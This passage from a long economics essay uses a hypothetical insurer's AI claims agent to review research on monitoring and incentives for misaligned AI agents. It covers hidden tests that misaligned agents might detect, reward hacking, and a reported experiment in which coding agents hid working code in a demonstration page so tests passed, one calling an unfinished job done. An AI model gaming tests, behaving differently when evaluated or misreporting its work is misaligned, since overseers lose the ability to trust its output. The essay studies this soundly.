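In theory, Larkfield could get the loss down to zero even with a biased monitor, by making the monitor choose from a menu of reward schedules, one for each bias the agent might have. The right schedule makes the agent pay exactly s. A wrong one sometimes makes the agent choose an absurd payment, which hurts the monitor more than it could gain by misreporting. Larkfield needs to know only a limit on the monitor's bias. But if that limit is 0.1, the absurd payments have to be either more than one and a half times the largest possible damage or well below zero. The model also assumes that the monitor detects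 the agent's bias perfectly. A real monitor would make mistakes, and under this scheme an honest mistake could lead to an absurd payment.

### Hiding which claims are real

*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) considers a sponsor that can neither restrict nor punish an agent. The sponsor can only test the agent, decide whether to deploy it, and prevent it from knowing whether a task is a test. The agent has no memory of earlier tasks. If a misaligned agent could recognise tests, it would behave well until deployment and then do what it wanted, so the tests would be worthless.

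Suppose a misaligned agent gains 1 if it misbehaves in production use, loses 1 if it behaves well there, and gets 0 if the sponsor does not deploy it. Because every task looks the same, it has to behave well with the same probability g each time. If the sponsor runs N tests and deploys only an agent that passes all of them, the agent's expected payoff is

gᴺ(1 − 2g),

which is highest at g = N/(2N + 2). With one test, g is 0.25, and a misaligned agent passes a quarter of the time. With five tests, g rises to about 0.42, but the chance of passing all five is only about 1.3%. An aligned agent always passes.

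Tests can also make an agent behave better even when they fail to screen it out. If the gain from misbehaving were 4 instead of 1, a misaligned agent would agree to behave well up to 80% of the time in return for deployment, and some sponsors would be willing to deploy it on those terms.

Many AI agents start each task with no memory of the last one, and Larkfield could slip fake claims into the live queue. The hard part is making the fake claims convincing. Bergemann and colleagues mention that Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, can distinguish evaluations from deployment when asked. Chen and colleagues show that with enough tests, a sponsor that keeps to its announced policy can still screen out misaligned agents that have partial information about which tasks are real.

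### Limiting what the agent can affect

A sponsor can also reduce how much depends on the agent's objective instead of trying to influence it. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in the first version of *Friend or Foe*, illustrate the danger of depending on that objective with a treatment that helps 40% of patients. Treating a patient is worth 1 if it helps and −1 if it doesn't, and not treating is worth 0. An AI system sees some attribute that splits the patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and reports how well the treatment works in each.

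Suppose the smaller group contains exactly the patients who would benefit. A misaligned system could report that the treatment works for nobody in the smaller group and for two-thirds of the larger one. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report is consistent with everything the doctors know. They treat everyone in the larger group, help nobody, and get a payoff of −0.6.

In the 2026 version, Fudenberg and Liang let the designer fix the share of patients to treat, and the AI chooses which ones. If the share is 40%, the worst possible payoff is −0.4. The designer can also withhold information from the AI. In one example, the treatment helps 4/9 of patients, and the designer puts a weight of 5/8 on the worst case and 3/8 on the best. With unrestricted information and a treatment share of 4/9, the weighted payoff is −1/9, so it would be better not to use the AI. The designer then lowers the treatment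 share to 1/6 and gives the AI only information that can't identify a group with a success rate below 1/3. The best payoff is now 1/6 and the worst is −1/18, so the weighted payoff is +1/36.

When there are several groups of patients, a cautious designer relies on the AI only for those where the success rate is close to one half. As she becomes less cautious, she also relies on it for groups where the outcome is more certain.

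None of this requires the AI to respond to incentives, which is a considerable advantage, but the designer has to know the success rate in each group. Larkfield could fix the share of claims its agent pays, and this would work in an ordinary month. After the flood, the share of valid claims changes, and the old quota could force the agent to decline honest customers.

### Permissions that change over time

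Bergemann and colleagues' framework is static, but Larkfield's agent will work for months. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) lets an agent's type change over time and uses future permissions as an incentive, so the agent's current actions affect which tools or spending limits it has later.

In one version of the model, the agent's type each period is a fixed fraction of the previous one plus a random change. The agent's initial private knowledge of its type therefore matters less over time, and the restrictions justified by that knowledge shrink at a steady rate. This gives some support to the common practice of starting with tight permissions and relaxing them. But permissions need not keep widening, because the sponsor may still need restrictions to deal with actions it cannot see. Tian also finds that better monitoring gives the sponsor more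 options, but that disclosing everything it finds is not always best.

### Do the assumptions hold?

Nearly all of these results require an agent with stable preferences. Some evidence suggests that AI models choose consistently. Bergemann and colleagues cite studies in which GPT models often passed standard tests of rational choice and larger models chose more consistently. In an experiment in *The Confidence Game* (2026), an AI agent estimated its payoff from each of two signals before sending one. Excluding ties, it sent the signal with the higher estimated payoff in 95.2% of 2,746 cases. But the prompt told the agent what to maximise, and the agent made the estimates itself, so this is evidence that it can act on a given objective, not that it has a lasting one.

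Preferences can also change. Chen, Hansen and Lu, in *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, report that retraining shifted the preferences they measured in a leading model. If a developer update raised the bias of Larkfield's agent from 0.2 to 0.4, keeping the old ceiling of 0.8 would give a loss of 0.088, slightly worse than paying 0.5 on every claim.

The bias may not have this simple form either. A ceiling on payments doesn't help with valid claims that the agent declines for missing paperwork. Bergemann and colleagues say they deliberately oversimplified their examples, and the numbers are better read as a guide to how the instruments interact than as estimates for any real system.

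Another assumption is that rewards still affect the agent's behaviour after deployment. A deployed model's weights are usually fixed, so subtracting 2ba from a score that no training procedure uses would change nothing. Larkfield would have to persuade the developer to retrain the agent. Ceilings don't have this problem, because a payment system can block a transfer whatever the agent prefers. Only the last row of the table above, which contains the most impressive result, depends on rewards.

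Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems to be cautious about resources, so that they would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. A misaligned system trained this way might accept a modest payment instead of attempting a risky rebellion. The proposal requires developers to instil the right attitude to risk in a system whose other preferences came out wrong, and it is unclear why they should expect to succeed at this when they failed at the rest.

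The sponsor also has to keep its commitments. When strong agents are more biased, Larkfield promises everyone the same ceiling of 0.7. If an agent then reveals that it is strong, Larkfield would gain by breaking the promise and lowering the ceiling to 0.6, which gives strong agents a reason to hide their ability again. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen find that when the sponsor cannot commit, hidden tests can still screen out misaligned agents but cannot discipline them as fully. If the agent remembers its past tasks and the sponsor varies only the number of tests, testing without commitment is worthless. Tian requires even more commitment, because the sponsor has to commit to a response to every possible history.

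In the models, the sponsor is a single decision-maker, but at Larkfield someone in particular has to keep the promise. Larkfield's actual ceiling is €5,000, and a person decides any claim above that. The limit slows closures, and the operations manager, whose bonus depends on closures, is well placed to argue for raising it.

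## Why would a manager with short-term targets stop checking?

Larkfield's operations manager has to get claims closed and check whether the agent is closing them correctly. Her bonus depends only on closing claims. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, describe conditions under which even a hard-working manager would neglect the checking.

### Two tasks and one bonus

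Let t₁ be the hours a week that the manager spends on throughput, and t₂ the hours she spends on monitoring. Larkfield can measure throughput but not how well she monitors. It pays her a fixed wage β plus a bonus α for each hour's worth of throughput, so on average she gets

αt₁ + β − C(t₁ + t₂).

The cost C depends only on her total hours, because an hour is equally tiring whichever task she spends it on. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that people don't dislike all work, so up to a point she will work for the wage alone, and she needs extra pay only for hours beyond that.

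Suppose the cost in euros is (t₁ + t₂ − 40)²/2 (again, the figures are invented). Without a bonus, she works 40 hours and doesn't mind how she divides them, so she will work the 34 hours on throughput and 6 on monitoring that Larkfield asks for. If Larkfield adds a bonus of €5 an hour for throughput, every hour she moves out of monitoring earns her €5 and costs her nothing, so she moves all six. She also works longer, until another hour would cost her more than €5, which happens at 45 hours. Throughput rises from 34 hours to 45, and six of the 11 extra hours come from monitoring.

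A smaller bonus would not help. At €1 an hour she would work 41 hours, and still spend none of them on monitoring.

If Larkfield could pay for both tasks, at rates α₁ and α₂, she would do some of each only if

α₁ = α₂ = C′(t₁ + t₂),

where C′ is the cost of one more hour. If the rates differ at all, the better-paid task gets everything. Economists usually call this the equal compensation principle. When nobody can measure monitoring, α₂ is zero, so α₁ has to be zero as well if Larkfield wants any monitoring done. Larkfield could try paying for something it can count, such as the number of logs she opens, but she can open a log without reading it.

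Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a builder renovating a house. The owner can tell whether the builder finishes on time but can't measure his courtesy or attention to detail. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the job is worthless without the unmeasured work, the best linear contract is a fixed wage, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. They use this to explain why home renovation contracts rarely reward finishing on time, although commercial construction contracts often do. Commercial buyers order more standardised work and can check its quality.

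A second result is that the firm should also pay an employee a fixed wage if her work affects the value of an asset that the firm owns and nobody can value accurately. A contractor who owns the asset should get strong incentives to produce, because she already has a reason to look after it. Holmstrom and Milgrom point to fast-food chains, where franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay. Monitoring the agent would help maintain its reliability and customers' trust, but Larkfield's manager can't take either with her when she leaves.

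### Why would anyone offer this bonus?

The model explains the manager's behaviour better than it explains her contract, because an employer who understood the model would not pay her for closures alone. Prendergast (1999), surveying research on incentives, reports the same prediction that firms should avoid performance pay where employees have a lot of room to shift effort between tasks. He also notes that then-recent empirical work had found employees shifting their effort in this way.

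Larkfield's bonus may be out of date. When forty adjusters decided the claims, each used her own judgement, which limited the harm a manager could do by pushing for closures. Then the AI agent took over the decisions, and nobody revised the bonus. This is a guess, but it would explain how sensible owners ended up with a contract they would not have designed.

They may also have had no better measure to use. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, studies contracts that pay for something other than what the principal wants. Such contracts generally fail to give the best incentives, even if the agent doesn't mind risk, and how well they work depends on how the measure relates to the principal's objective. This problem can arise even if the manager has only one task. Suppose an extra closure is worth €20 to Larkfield in an ordinary month but costs it €100 in a flood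 month, because hurried decisions are so often wrong. Larkfield would most need the manager to slow down in the flood month, but she would still push hard for closures because her bonus is the same in both months. This could happen even though closures and profits might rise together for most of the year.

Baker's later paper, *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002), characterises performance measures by the two properties in its title. A count of closures carries little risk for the manager, because she largely controls it, but it is highly distorted. Larkfield could instead tie her pay to the eventual cost of wrong decisions. That measure would be much less distorted but riskier for her, because large losses are rare and may come to light years later.

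### A loss that probably won't happen

As an illustration, suppose that monitoring the agent costs €40,000 a quarter, mostly in staff time, and cuts the chance of a €4 million loss from 3% to 1% a quarter. Such a loss could be the cost of reopening thousands of wrongly declined claims. Monitoring then reduces Larkfield's expected losses by €80,000 a quarter (2% of €4 million).

The manager calculates differently because the full €40,000 comes out of her budget now, but she expects to be held responsible for only 20% of such losses. She may have changed jobs by the time a loss emerges, or her superiors may blame the developer.

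| Per quarter | Larkfield | Manager |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of monitoring | €40,000 | €40,000 |
| Average loss avoided | €80,000 | €16,000 |
| Net benefit | €40,000 | −€24,000 |

So she stops checking, although she has judged the risk correctly. Monitoring would be worth its cost to her only if she expected to answer for at least half of the losses, or a larger share if she also counted the extra claims her staff could close in that time. The €4 million is also only what Larkfield itself would pay, which depends on what customers and courts can make it pay.

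Her decision will probably look like a good one. Without monitoring, the chance of getting through two years with no loss is 0.97⁸, or 78%. In that case, she will have saved €320,000 and can report that nothing went wrong. A loss becomes more likely than not only after 23 quarters, or nearly six years.

The owners learn very little from those two years without a loss. With monitoring, the chance of no loss would have been 0.99⁸, or 92%. If they started with a 50% chance that the manager was monitoring, they should now raise it only to 54%. When losses are this rare, a clean record is therefore almost no evidence that anyone has been checking. The manager also learns less about the agent than she might think. If she started out thinking it equally likely that the agent carried the 3% risk or no risk, eight clean quarters should only lower the probability that it is risky to 44%.

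In practice she would have to estimate the 3% and the 1%, and monitoring is one of the main ways to do that. Once she stops monitoring, she is likely to base her estimates more and more on the quiet quarters.

### Pressure on the people above her

Larkfield's owners could change the bonus, but the executives who run the company for them may have short-term worries of their own. *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) shows that executives may sacrifice a company's future to inflate its current earnings, even if investors aren't fooled at all. Many economists used to dismiss this concern, arguing that investors can see through inflated earnings.

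In his model, executives can raise this year's earnings by an amount b, which reduces next year's earnings by c(b). They might do it by cancelling a worthwhile investment. The first euro costs 1 + r next year, where r is the return that shareholders require, and each further euro costs more, so the firm is worth most when b is zero. Investors cannot observe b. They use current earnings to forecast later ones, and an extra euro this year raises their forecast for every future year by a₀. The executives sell a fraction π of their shares each year and keep the rest. They therefore go on boosting earnings until

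c′(b) = [(1 + r)/(1 − π)] × (1 + πa₀/r).

If they never sell, π is zero and they leave earnings alone. But if r is 10%, a₀ is 0.5, and they sell just 10% of their shares, c′(b) is about 1.83. They then give up €1.83 next year to get the last extra euro this year, although the firm loses whenever it gives up more than €1.10.

Investors expect executives to inflate earnings and subtract b from the reported figure, so on average the executives fool nobody. They still can't stop, because investors would also subtract b from the earnings of a firm that had not inflated them, and so undervalue its shares. Stein compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma.

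The result depends on outsiders being unable to see the sacrifice. Investors notice if a firm cancels a new factory, but they are less likely to notice if it cuts the staff who look after clients, because those wages appear in the accounts as ordinary operating costs. Stein concludes that managers are least likely to sacrifice the investments that show up most clearly in the accounts. Paying people to read an AI agent's logs is among the least visible investments, since it looks like overhead and its main benefit is losses that don't happen. An insurer might well keep an expensive monitoring system that has its own line in the accounts and cut the people who were supposed to read its alerts.

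Stein's model does not include a claims department, and a quarterly closure target is only one way that stock market pressure might reach one. Aghion and Stein (2008) bring the two theories closer together by treating a firm's choice between growth and profit margins as a multitask problem like Holmstrom and Milgrom's. *Are US Firms and Markets Becoming more short term oriented* offers some evidence for the general pattern, citing surveys in which firms passed up profitable investments to meet earnings targets. Stein warned that short-termism would be hard to test for directly, because accounting data don't show the cuts that matter most.

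### The same target acts on the AI system

The closure target can also change what the AI agent does. Larkfield's developer trained the agent to match past adjusters, and the manager's bonus didn't affect that training. But she chooses which version of the agent to keep, and she can influence its instructions and any further training. Suppose one version closes 10,000 claims a quarter and another closes 10,600, because it declines claims with missing receipts instead of writing to the customers. She would naturally choose the second, without intending to harm anyone. Because of the target, she would then have both chosen an agent that wrongly declines claims and stopped the monitoring that would have revealed the problem.

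Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory to the AI system itself. "Reward hacking" means getting a high score without doing what the score was supposed to reward. In their model, the system divides a fixed budget of effort among several qualities of its work, and the evaluation covers only some of them. Each quality i has a true value wᵢ to the principal, and each one that the evaluation covers also has a weight rᵢ in the score. The system behaves as if the value of each quality were

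λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the evaluation covers it, and (1 − λ)wᵢ if it doesn't.

Here λ is between 0 and 1, and is higher the more the score, rather than what the principal wants, drives the system's behaviour. Wang and Huang prove that qualities outside the evaluation get less effort than they should, except those that would have received none anyway.

As a simple case, suppose Larkfield values speed and fairness equally, but the evaluation covers only speed, weighted at its true value. The amount of each quality is the square root of the effort spent on it, so effort has diminishing returns. The ideal is to split effort equally between the two.

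| λ | Effort on speed | Effort on fairness | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 53% | 47% | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 20% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 1% | 23% |

Wang and Huang describe reward hacking as a structural equilibrium rather than a bug that developers can fix. The table shows that this may matter little in practice. In their model, some distortion is inevitable whenever λ is above zero, but Larkfield would never notice it if λ were small, and the theorem gives no reason to expect a large λ. Wang and Huang suggest estimating λ by comparing how a system behaves with and without evaluation. This is reasonable, but somebody would have to check the system's work when it isn't under evaluation, and the method could fail if the system can tell when it is being evaluated.

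They also argue that the problem gets worse as AI agents gain more tools. Each tool adds something to check, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If every pair interacts, 7 tools produce at least 28 things to check and 28 tools produce at least 406. A sponsor that could make only four checks per tool would cover all 28 things for 7 tools, but only 112 of the 406, or 28%, for 28 tools. The argument assumes that a fixed share of all pairs interact, and real tools may interact less than that.

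Wang and Huang reject the idea that a single overall score could solve the problem, because one number covers only one dimension of quality. This part of their argument is weak, since a single number that rose and fell exactly with what Larkfield wants would cause no distortion. Baker's work suggests that distortion depends on how the measure relates to the objective, and nobody at Larkfield has a number that tracks the objective that closely. Wang and Huang report no experiments, but they propose giving the same model more tools and seeing whether the unevaluated parts of its work get worse. They also conjecture, without a full proof, that sufficiently capable systems would start putting effort into making their work harder to evaluate.

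### Coding agents that build what the tests check

*Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) provides some experimental evidence. The researchers gave GitHub's Copilot coding agent a working data table for websites and told it to rebuild the table in a different programming framework, as a library of parts that other programmers could reuse. One version of the agent ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and the other on GPT-5.5. The researchers judged the results with 222 automatic tests of behaviour such as sorting rows and resizing columns. The tests needed a page to click on, so they ran on a demonstration page that was supposed to use the library.

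Each version attempted the task nine times. In three attempts it had no access to the tests. In the other six it could run them as it worked and see which failed, but it couldn't read their code.

When the agents didn't have access to the tests, they delivered real but unfinished libraries that passed between 148 and 189 of the 222 tests. When they did have access, 11 of the 12 attempts passed at least 221. But in 7 of the 12 attempts, at least one of the library's four main parts was missing or unused. The agent had put the working code in the demonstration page, where the tests would run it but other programmers couldn't reuse it.

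The researchers confirmed this by disabling parts of the libraries. In one GPT-5.5 attempt, they disabled the library's code for resizing columns, and all 29 resizing tests still passed. The same change made 12 of the 29 fail in a Claude attempt that had used its library properly. In another GPT-5.5 attempt, the agent wrote a single 1,758-line file with no library and described the job as finished.

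Instructions helped Claude but not GPT-5.5. In half of the attempts with tests, the prompt described the tests as a development aid and not the goal. Claude then built a proper library in all three attempts. GPT-5.5 did so in only one, in which it never ran the tests, and that attempt passed 161 tests. Under a looser prompt, Claude left parts of the library missing or unused in two of three attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in all three.

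Nobody retrained these agents during the experiment, so a target can apparently change what an AI agent delivers just by being available while the agent works. The tests were accurate, in that a correct library would have passed them all. Larkfield's closure count is also accurate, because every claim in it is closed.

Eighteen attempts at one task are too few to show how common this is, and Ma and colleagues leave that question open. They conclude that none of the agents, on its own initiative, checked its work as a user would. Other models may do better. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026) recorded whether coding agents ran their own demonstration program at least once before finishing, which is a much lower bar. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in every trial, GPT-5 in 53% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 20%. A related problem appears in *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which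 coding agents have to build other AI agents. Attempts that scored 90 or above by the end of development delivered agents that averaged 9.9 on cases withheld from the coding agents.

### When targets help

Targets can also improve monitoring, most simply by making it easier to fund. If the closure figures show that the agent saves Larkfield €500,000 a quarter, a request for €40,000 to monitor it is much easier to approve than it would have been during a small trial.

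Short-term targets can also expose failures early. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, agents without access to the tests left out between 33 and 74 of the 222 behaviours and stopped work anyway. With access, Claude produced a library that was in full use and passed every test in four attempts out of six. Even then, it dropped work that the tests didn't reward. It had written 10 or 11 test files of its own in each attempt without access, but wrote none in any attempt with access.

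Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory allows for tasks that support each other. The manager gives up monitoring completely only because the two tasks compete for the same hours. In a more general version, where she does some monitoring without being paid for it and doesn't mind risk, the best bonus for throughput is

α₁ = B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂.

B₁ and B₂ are the values to Larkfield of a little more throughput and a little more monitoring. C₁₂ is positive if doing more of one task makes the other harder, and negative if it makes the other easier. C₂₂ is how quickly monitoring gets harder as the manager does more of it. Suppose B₁ is €30 and B₂ is €40. If C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.5, the best bonus is €10. If it is −0.25, the best bonus is €40, which is more than the throughput is worth, because the bonus also encourages monitoring. This could happen at Larkfield if the manager learned from the logs why customers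 keep sending claims back, and fixing the cause helped her close claims faster.

A good count of closures might even help Larkfield reward work it can't count. The manager's boss could promise her a bonus based on his own judgement of her monitoring, but she couldn't enforce that promise in court. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, show that better objective measures can sometimes make such promises more credible by making the working relationship more valuable, which gives the firm more to lose if it breaks its word. The boss would still need to be able to recognise good monitoring.

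Finally, some monitoring is worth cutting. Larkfield's monitoring costs €40,000 a quarter, so it has to reduce the chance of the €4 million loss by at least one percentage point to pay for itself. If the staff only read random files, which rarely include the cases that matter, they might reduce that chance from 3% to 2.5%. That reduction is worth €20,000, so a manager who cancelled the work to meet her budget would leave the owners better off. Stein discusses a broader argument of this kind by the economist Michael Jensen, who held that pressure from investors stops managers from spending the firm's money on whatever suits them. Stein replies that outsiders can't be sure that only the wasteful spending will go, because they can't see everything behind a manager's decisions.

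Larkfield's manager would also cancel the monitoring whether it was excellent or useless. Monitoring that removed the whole 3% risk would save the firm €120,000 a quarter, but her 20% share of that is €24,000, less than the €40,000 the monitoring costs her. The owners therefore can't tell from her decision whether the monitoring worked.

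## Do competition and liability make sponsors monitor enough?

If Larkfield's owners scrapped the closure bonus and made the operations manager responsible for all the company's potential losses, she would buy all the monitoring that pays for itself. This could still be too little, because Larkfield counts only its own losses. A badly monitored agent also harms customers who never appeal, and perhaps other insurers that rely on the same payment network. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality.

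In the earlier example, monitoring cost €40,000 a quarter and cut the expected cost of a €4 million loss by €80,000. If three-quarters of the harm falls on outsiders, monitoring saves Larkfield only €20,000, and even owners who aren't focused on the short term would cancel it. Whether sponsors monitor enough therefore depends largely on which losses markets and courts make them bear.

### How prices can restrain an agent

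In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) asks whether markets could restrain a misaligned agent that nobody can control directly. Pinter is an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, but the views in the paper are his own.

His economy has many small, identical firms. Each has an amount A of AI capacity, such as computing time, which its agent splits between useful work a and diversion b. At Larkfield, diversion might mean spending computing time on case notes that score well in an automatic quality check, at the expense of working out whether the claims are valid. Once the agent has chosen, the owner hires workers to go with the useful capacity. The agent cares about the firm's profit but also about a proxy score, so it chooses b to maximise

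m × Π(A − b) + ψ log(1 + b/b₀).

Π is the profit from useful capacity, and ψ is the weight on the proxy score. The constant b₀ sets how quickly the rewards from further diversion shrink, and m is the share of profit that firms can expect to keep after allowing for a possible economy-wide loss. If the agent diverts anything, it stops where

m × Π′(a) = ψ/(b₀ + b).

The left side is the profit it gives up by diverting one more unit, and the right side is what it gains in score.

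If every agent diverts more, firms want fewer workers, and since the number of workers is fixed, wages fall. The remaining useful capacity becomes more profitable at the margin, partly because there is less of it and partly because wages are lower. This gives each agent a stronger reason to return to useful work, an effect Pinter calls price discipline. Falling wages account for only a small part of the effect, though. With the parameters of his main example, halving useful capacity raises its marginal profit by 74%, but diminishing returns alone would raise it by 59% even if wages didn't change.

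An agent with a low enough ψ may divert nothing, because even the first diverted unit would cost more profit than its score is worth. Its behaviour would then look perfect even though its objective differs from the firm's.

### Why low and high diversion can both last

Price discipline weakens once diversion can hurt everyone. Pinter assumes that total diversion X causes a common loss with probability

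q = 1 − e^(−ξX),

where ξ measures how sensitive the risk is to diversion. The loss leaves people with only a fraction ρ of their income, so m = 1 − q + ρq. He gives two ways this could happen. Agents might interfere with systems outside their own firm, as in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, or a failure at one firm might spread through systems that many firms share.

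The loss reduces profits but not the proxy score, since an agent that has passed its quality check keeps the credit even if the insurer later collapses. Agents that expect a lot of diversion elsewhere therefore expect firms to keep less of their profit. This makes useful work less attractive to them, so they divert more as well, and the expectation can become self-fulfilling.

In the main example, agents' expectations turn out to be correct when diversion is about 3%, 35% or 87% of capacity. The middle level is unstable because small errors grow if agents keep revising their expectations to match what happened. The table applies the agent's condition to the other two levels.

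| | Low diversion | High diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity diverted | 3% | 87% |
| Chance of the common loss | 14% | 99% |
| Profit from one more useful unit, before any loss | 0.205 | 1.05 |
| Share of profit firms expect to keep | 86% | 2.3% |
| Profit from one more useful unit, allowing for the loss | 0.176 | 0.024 |
| Score from one more diverted unit | 0.176 | 0.024 |

Price discipline is much stronger in the right-hand column, where useful work is about five times as profitable at the margin, but it still fails because firms can expect to keep almost none of that profit. The agents in both columns have the same objective, so even a sponsor that knew the objective perfectly could not predict the outcome from it.

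The example is extreme, since the common loss destroys 99% of output. Pinter proves that there is only one outcome whenever

ξ(1 − ρ)(A + b₀) / [4(1 − γ)] < 1,

where γ is the percentage by which output rises when useful capacity rises by 1%. The example gives 1.7. A milder loss, or one that depends less on diversion, would bring the figure below 1.

### Can firms spend too much on verification?

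In the model so far, the owners could not influence their agents. Pinter then lets them buy verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder to get credit for work that only looks right. Verification of intensity s reduces the weight on the proxy score from ψ to ψe^(−s), and each further unit costs more than the last.

If there is no common loss, owners buy too much verification. Each owner decides how much to buy on the assumption that wages will stay the same. But when all of them verify more, useful production grows, firms compete for the same workers, and wages rise. Higher wages make useful AI work less profitable, so agents divert some of the recovered capacity again. Owners therefore get less for their money than they expected, and a small coordinated cut in verification would leave people better off.

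When a common loss is possible, verification also makes it less likely, but no owner counts the benefit to everyone else. Owners may then verify too little or too much, depending on whether that uncounted benefit or the wage effect is larger. In one numerical example, a common loss would halve incomes, and firms choose a level of verification at which agents still divert 37% of capacity. The uncounted benefit in this example is about four times the wage effect under Pinter's formulas, so firms verify too little.

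He gets a clearer answer when firms move money from AI capacity to verification. If all firms start from what each would choose for itself and cut capacity by just enough to pay for extra verification, the better-controlled agents do as much useful work as before. In effect, the firms give up only capacity that the agents would have diverted. Spending and output stay the same to a first approximation, and the common loss becomes less likely. Because firms can then expect to keep more of their profit, agents do slightly more useful work. People are better off, even in cases where extra verification at unchanged capacity would have made them worse off.

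This requires moderate risk feedback, meaning that a rise in expected diversion causes a smaller rise in actual diversion. It also requires coordination, because a firm that made the shift alone would gain nothing. It had already made its own best choice and is too small to affect the common risk. A subsidy for verification might not produce the same shift, and Pinter says its effect would need a separate calculation.

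Installing too much AI capacity is part of the same problem. In a one-industry example, firms install 1 unit each when about 0.86 would be best. With two industries, the result can reverse. If makers of consumer devices add AI capacity, software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises, which can draw software agents back to useful work. In one example, a small charge on AI capacity makes people better off if it falls on one industry and worse off if it falls on the other, so a regulator would have to know a lot about both industries.

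The finding that firms may verify too much is somewhat doubtful. Higher wages only move income from owners to workers, so in this model they do harm only by making agents divert more. That assumes agents foresee the owner's hiring and adjust to its cost. Larkfield's claims agent has no information about wages, and nobody has trained it to respond to them. If agents ignore wages, the reason for overspending disappears but the uncounted benefit remains, so firms would verify too little whenever diversion can cause a common loss.

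### Where the calibration comes from

Pinter also runs the model with numerical values, and the results look reassuring. Agents divert between 1.0% and 6.6% of capacity, the yearly chance of a common loss is between 0.1% and 1.3%, and the model has only one possible outcome.

However, the inputs were guesses from language models. He asked four models, one each from the Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok families, to assess an imaginary economy of 10,000 software firms, and collected three responses from each. He asked how strongly agents would be drawn to the proxy (most responses gave this as the share of capacity agents would divert if there were no common risk), how likely a common loss would be if agents diverted 10% of their capacity, and how much income would remain after such a loss.

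The central guesses for diversion without common risk ranged from 1% to 6.5%, and the model added at most 0.13 percentage points, so the headline range is nearly the same as the input range. Pinter acknowledges that low diversion is largely an input. He could not confirm the exact versions of the language models, and their definitions of diversion differed. Some covered gaming tests inside a firm, while others covered actions that affect shared systems.

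The less central answers are much less comforting. In two of the 36 scenarios in the responses, the chance of a common loss is about 68% and 83%. Pinter could also produce three possible outcomes by combining values from within the ranges of a single response. The calibration helps show which quantities to measure, but it is not evidence that real agents divert little.

Pinter also considers sponsors that share a provider, with a single controller directing the agents at many firms. The controller takes into account that diversion lowers its clients' wage bills, which encourages diversion, and that diversion endangers all of its clients, which discourages it. At the same central guesses, the wage effect is larger in his formula, so putting more firms under one controller would increase diversion.

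### When automation gets cheaper and checking does not

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, are more worried that people will be unable to check what AI systems produce. For each task they compare a cost to automate with a cost to verify:

cost to automate = i/K, cost to verify = w × f/S.

In the automation cost, i is how hard the task is to automate and K is computing power, so this cost falls as computing gets cheaper. In the verification cost, w is an expert's wage, S is her experience, and f is how long it takes to learn the true outcome. Firms automate a task if automating it costs less than the wage. They can afford to verify it if verification costs less than their budget B, the most they are willing to pay for it.

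Suppose w is 40, S is 10 and B is 20. Verification is then affordable only for tasks where f is less than 5 days. Ten times the computing power would make many more tasks worth automating, but the limit would still be 5 days. Someone might notice a wrong payment to a customer within that time, but a wrongly declined flood claim could go unnoticed for months.

The limit may even tighten. People gain experience partly by doing routine work, and firms are giving that work to AI systems. If S falls from 10 to 6, the limit drops to 3 days. The corrections that experts make also become training data, which helps to automate the next set of tasks. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect a growing group of tasks that are cheap to automate and too expensive to check. They think that firms will often automate these tasks anyway, and they measure the result by

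X = (1 − t)(1 − v)L,

where t is how well aligned the agents are, v is the verified share of their work, and L is the number of agents deployed. X is unverified, misaligned work, which uses up real resources and passes for good output until something goes wrong. With t = 0.9, v = 0.3 and L = 1,000,

X = 0.1 × 0.7 × 1,000 = 70.

If the firm doubles its agents to 2,000 but its experts can still check the work of only 300, v falls to 0.15 and X rises to 170. To keep X at 70, the experts would have to check the work of 1,300 agents.

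The formula illustrates this kind of pressure better than it measures it. It treats verified work as harmless and unverified agents as no worse aligned than the rest. But if firms check the easy tasks and skip the obscure ones, the unchecked work could well be worse than average.

AI systems could do the checking much more cheaply, but Catalini and colleagues warn that this can create false confidence, because systems with similar training tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose an AI checker raises the verified share from 0.3 to 0.9 but approves every mistake the agents make. The formula would then give a value for X of 10 instead of 70, even though nothing had improved.

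### Liability and the verification budget

The budget B depends on what a failure would cost the firm. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to pay for expert verification where liability is strict or regulators are demanding, as in healthcare, financial services and defence. Where harm is spread thinly over many people, enforcement is weak, or the penalty for failure is low, they claim the budget collapses and firms deploy agents without expert oversight.

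They sketch this argument without deriving it. Their core model takes the budget B as given, and they prove only that a larger budget never reduces the verified share. At Larkfield, for example, the budget would be €80,000 a quarter times the share of the harm that the company has to pay for. Monitoring costs €40,000, so the owners would stop buying it if that share fell below half. If the share were 1%, they would pay no more than €800.

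Even without liability, Larkfield would have some reason to check the agent's decisions. The company loses money when the agent pays an invalid claim, but it saves money when the agent declines a valid one, unless the customer contests the decision. An insurer without liability would therefore check payments carefully and ignore refusals. Its total spending on monitoring could look reasonable even though none of it protected flood victims from wrongful refusals.

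### Where the two models disagree

| | Pinter | Catalini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
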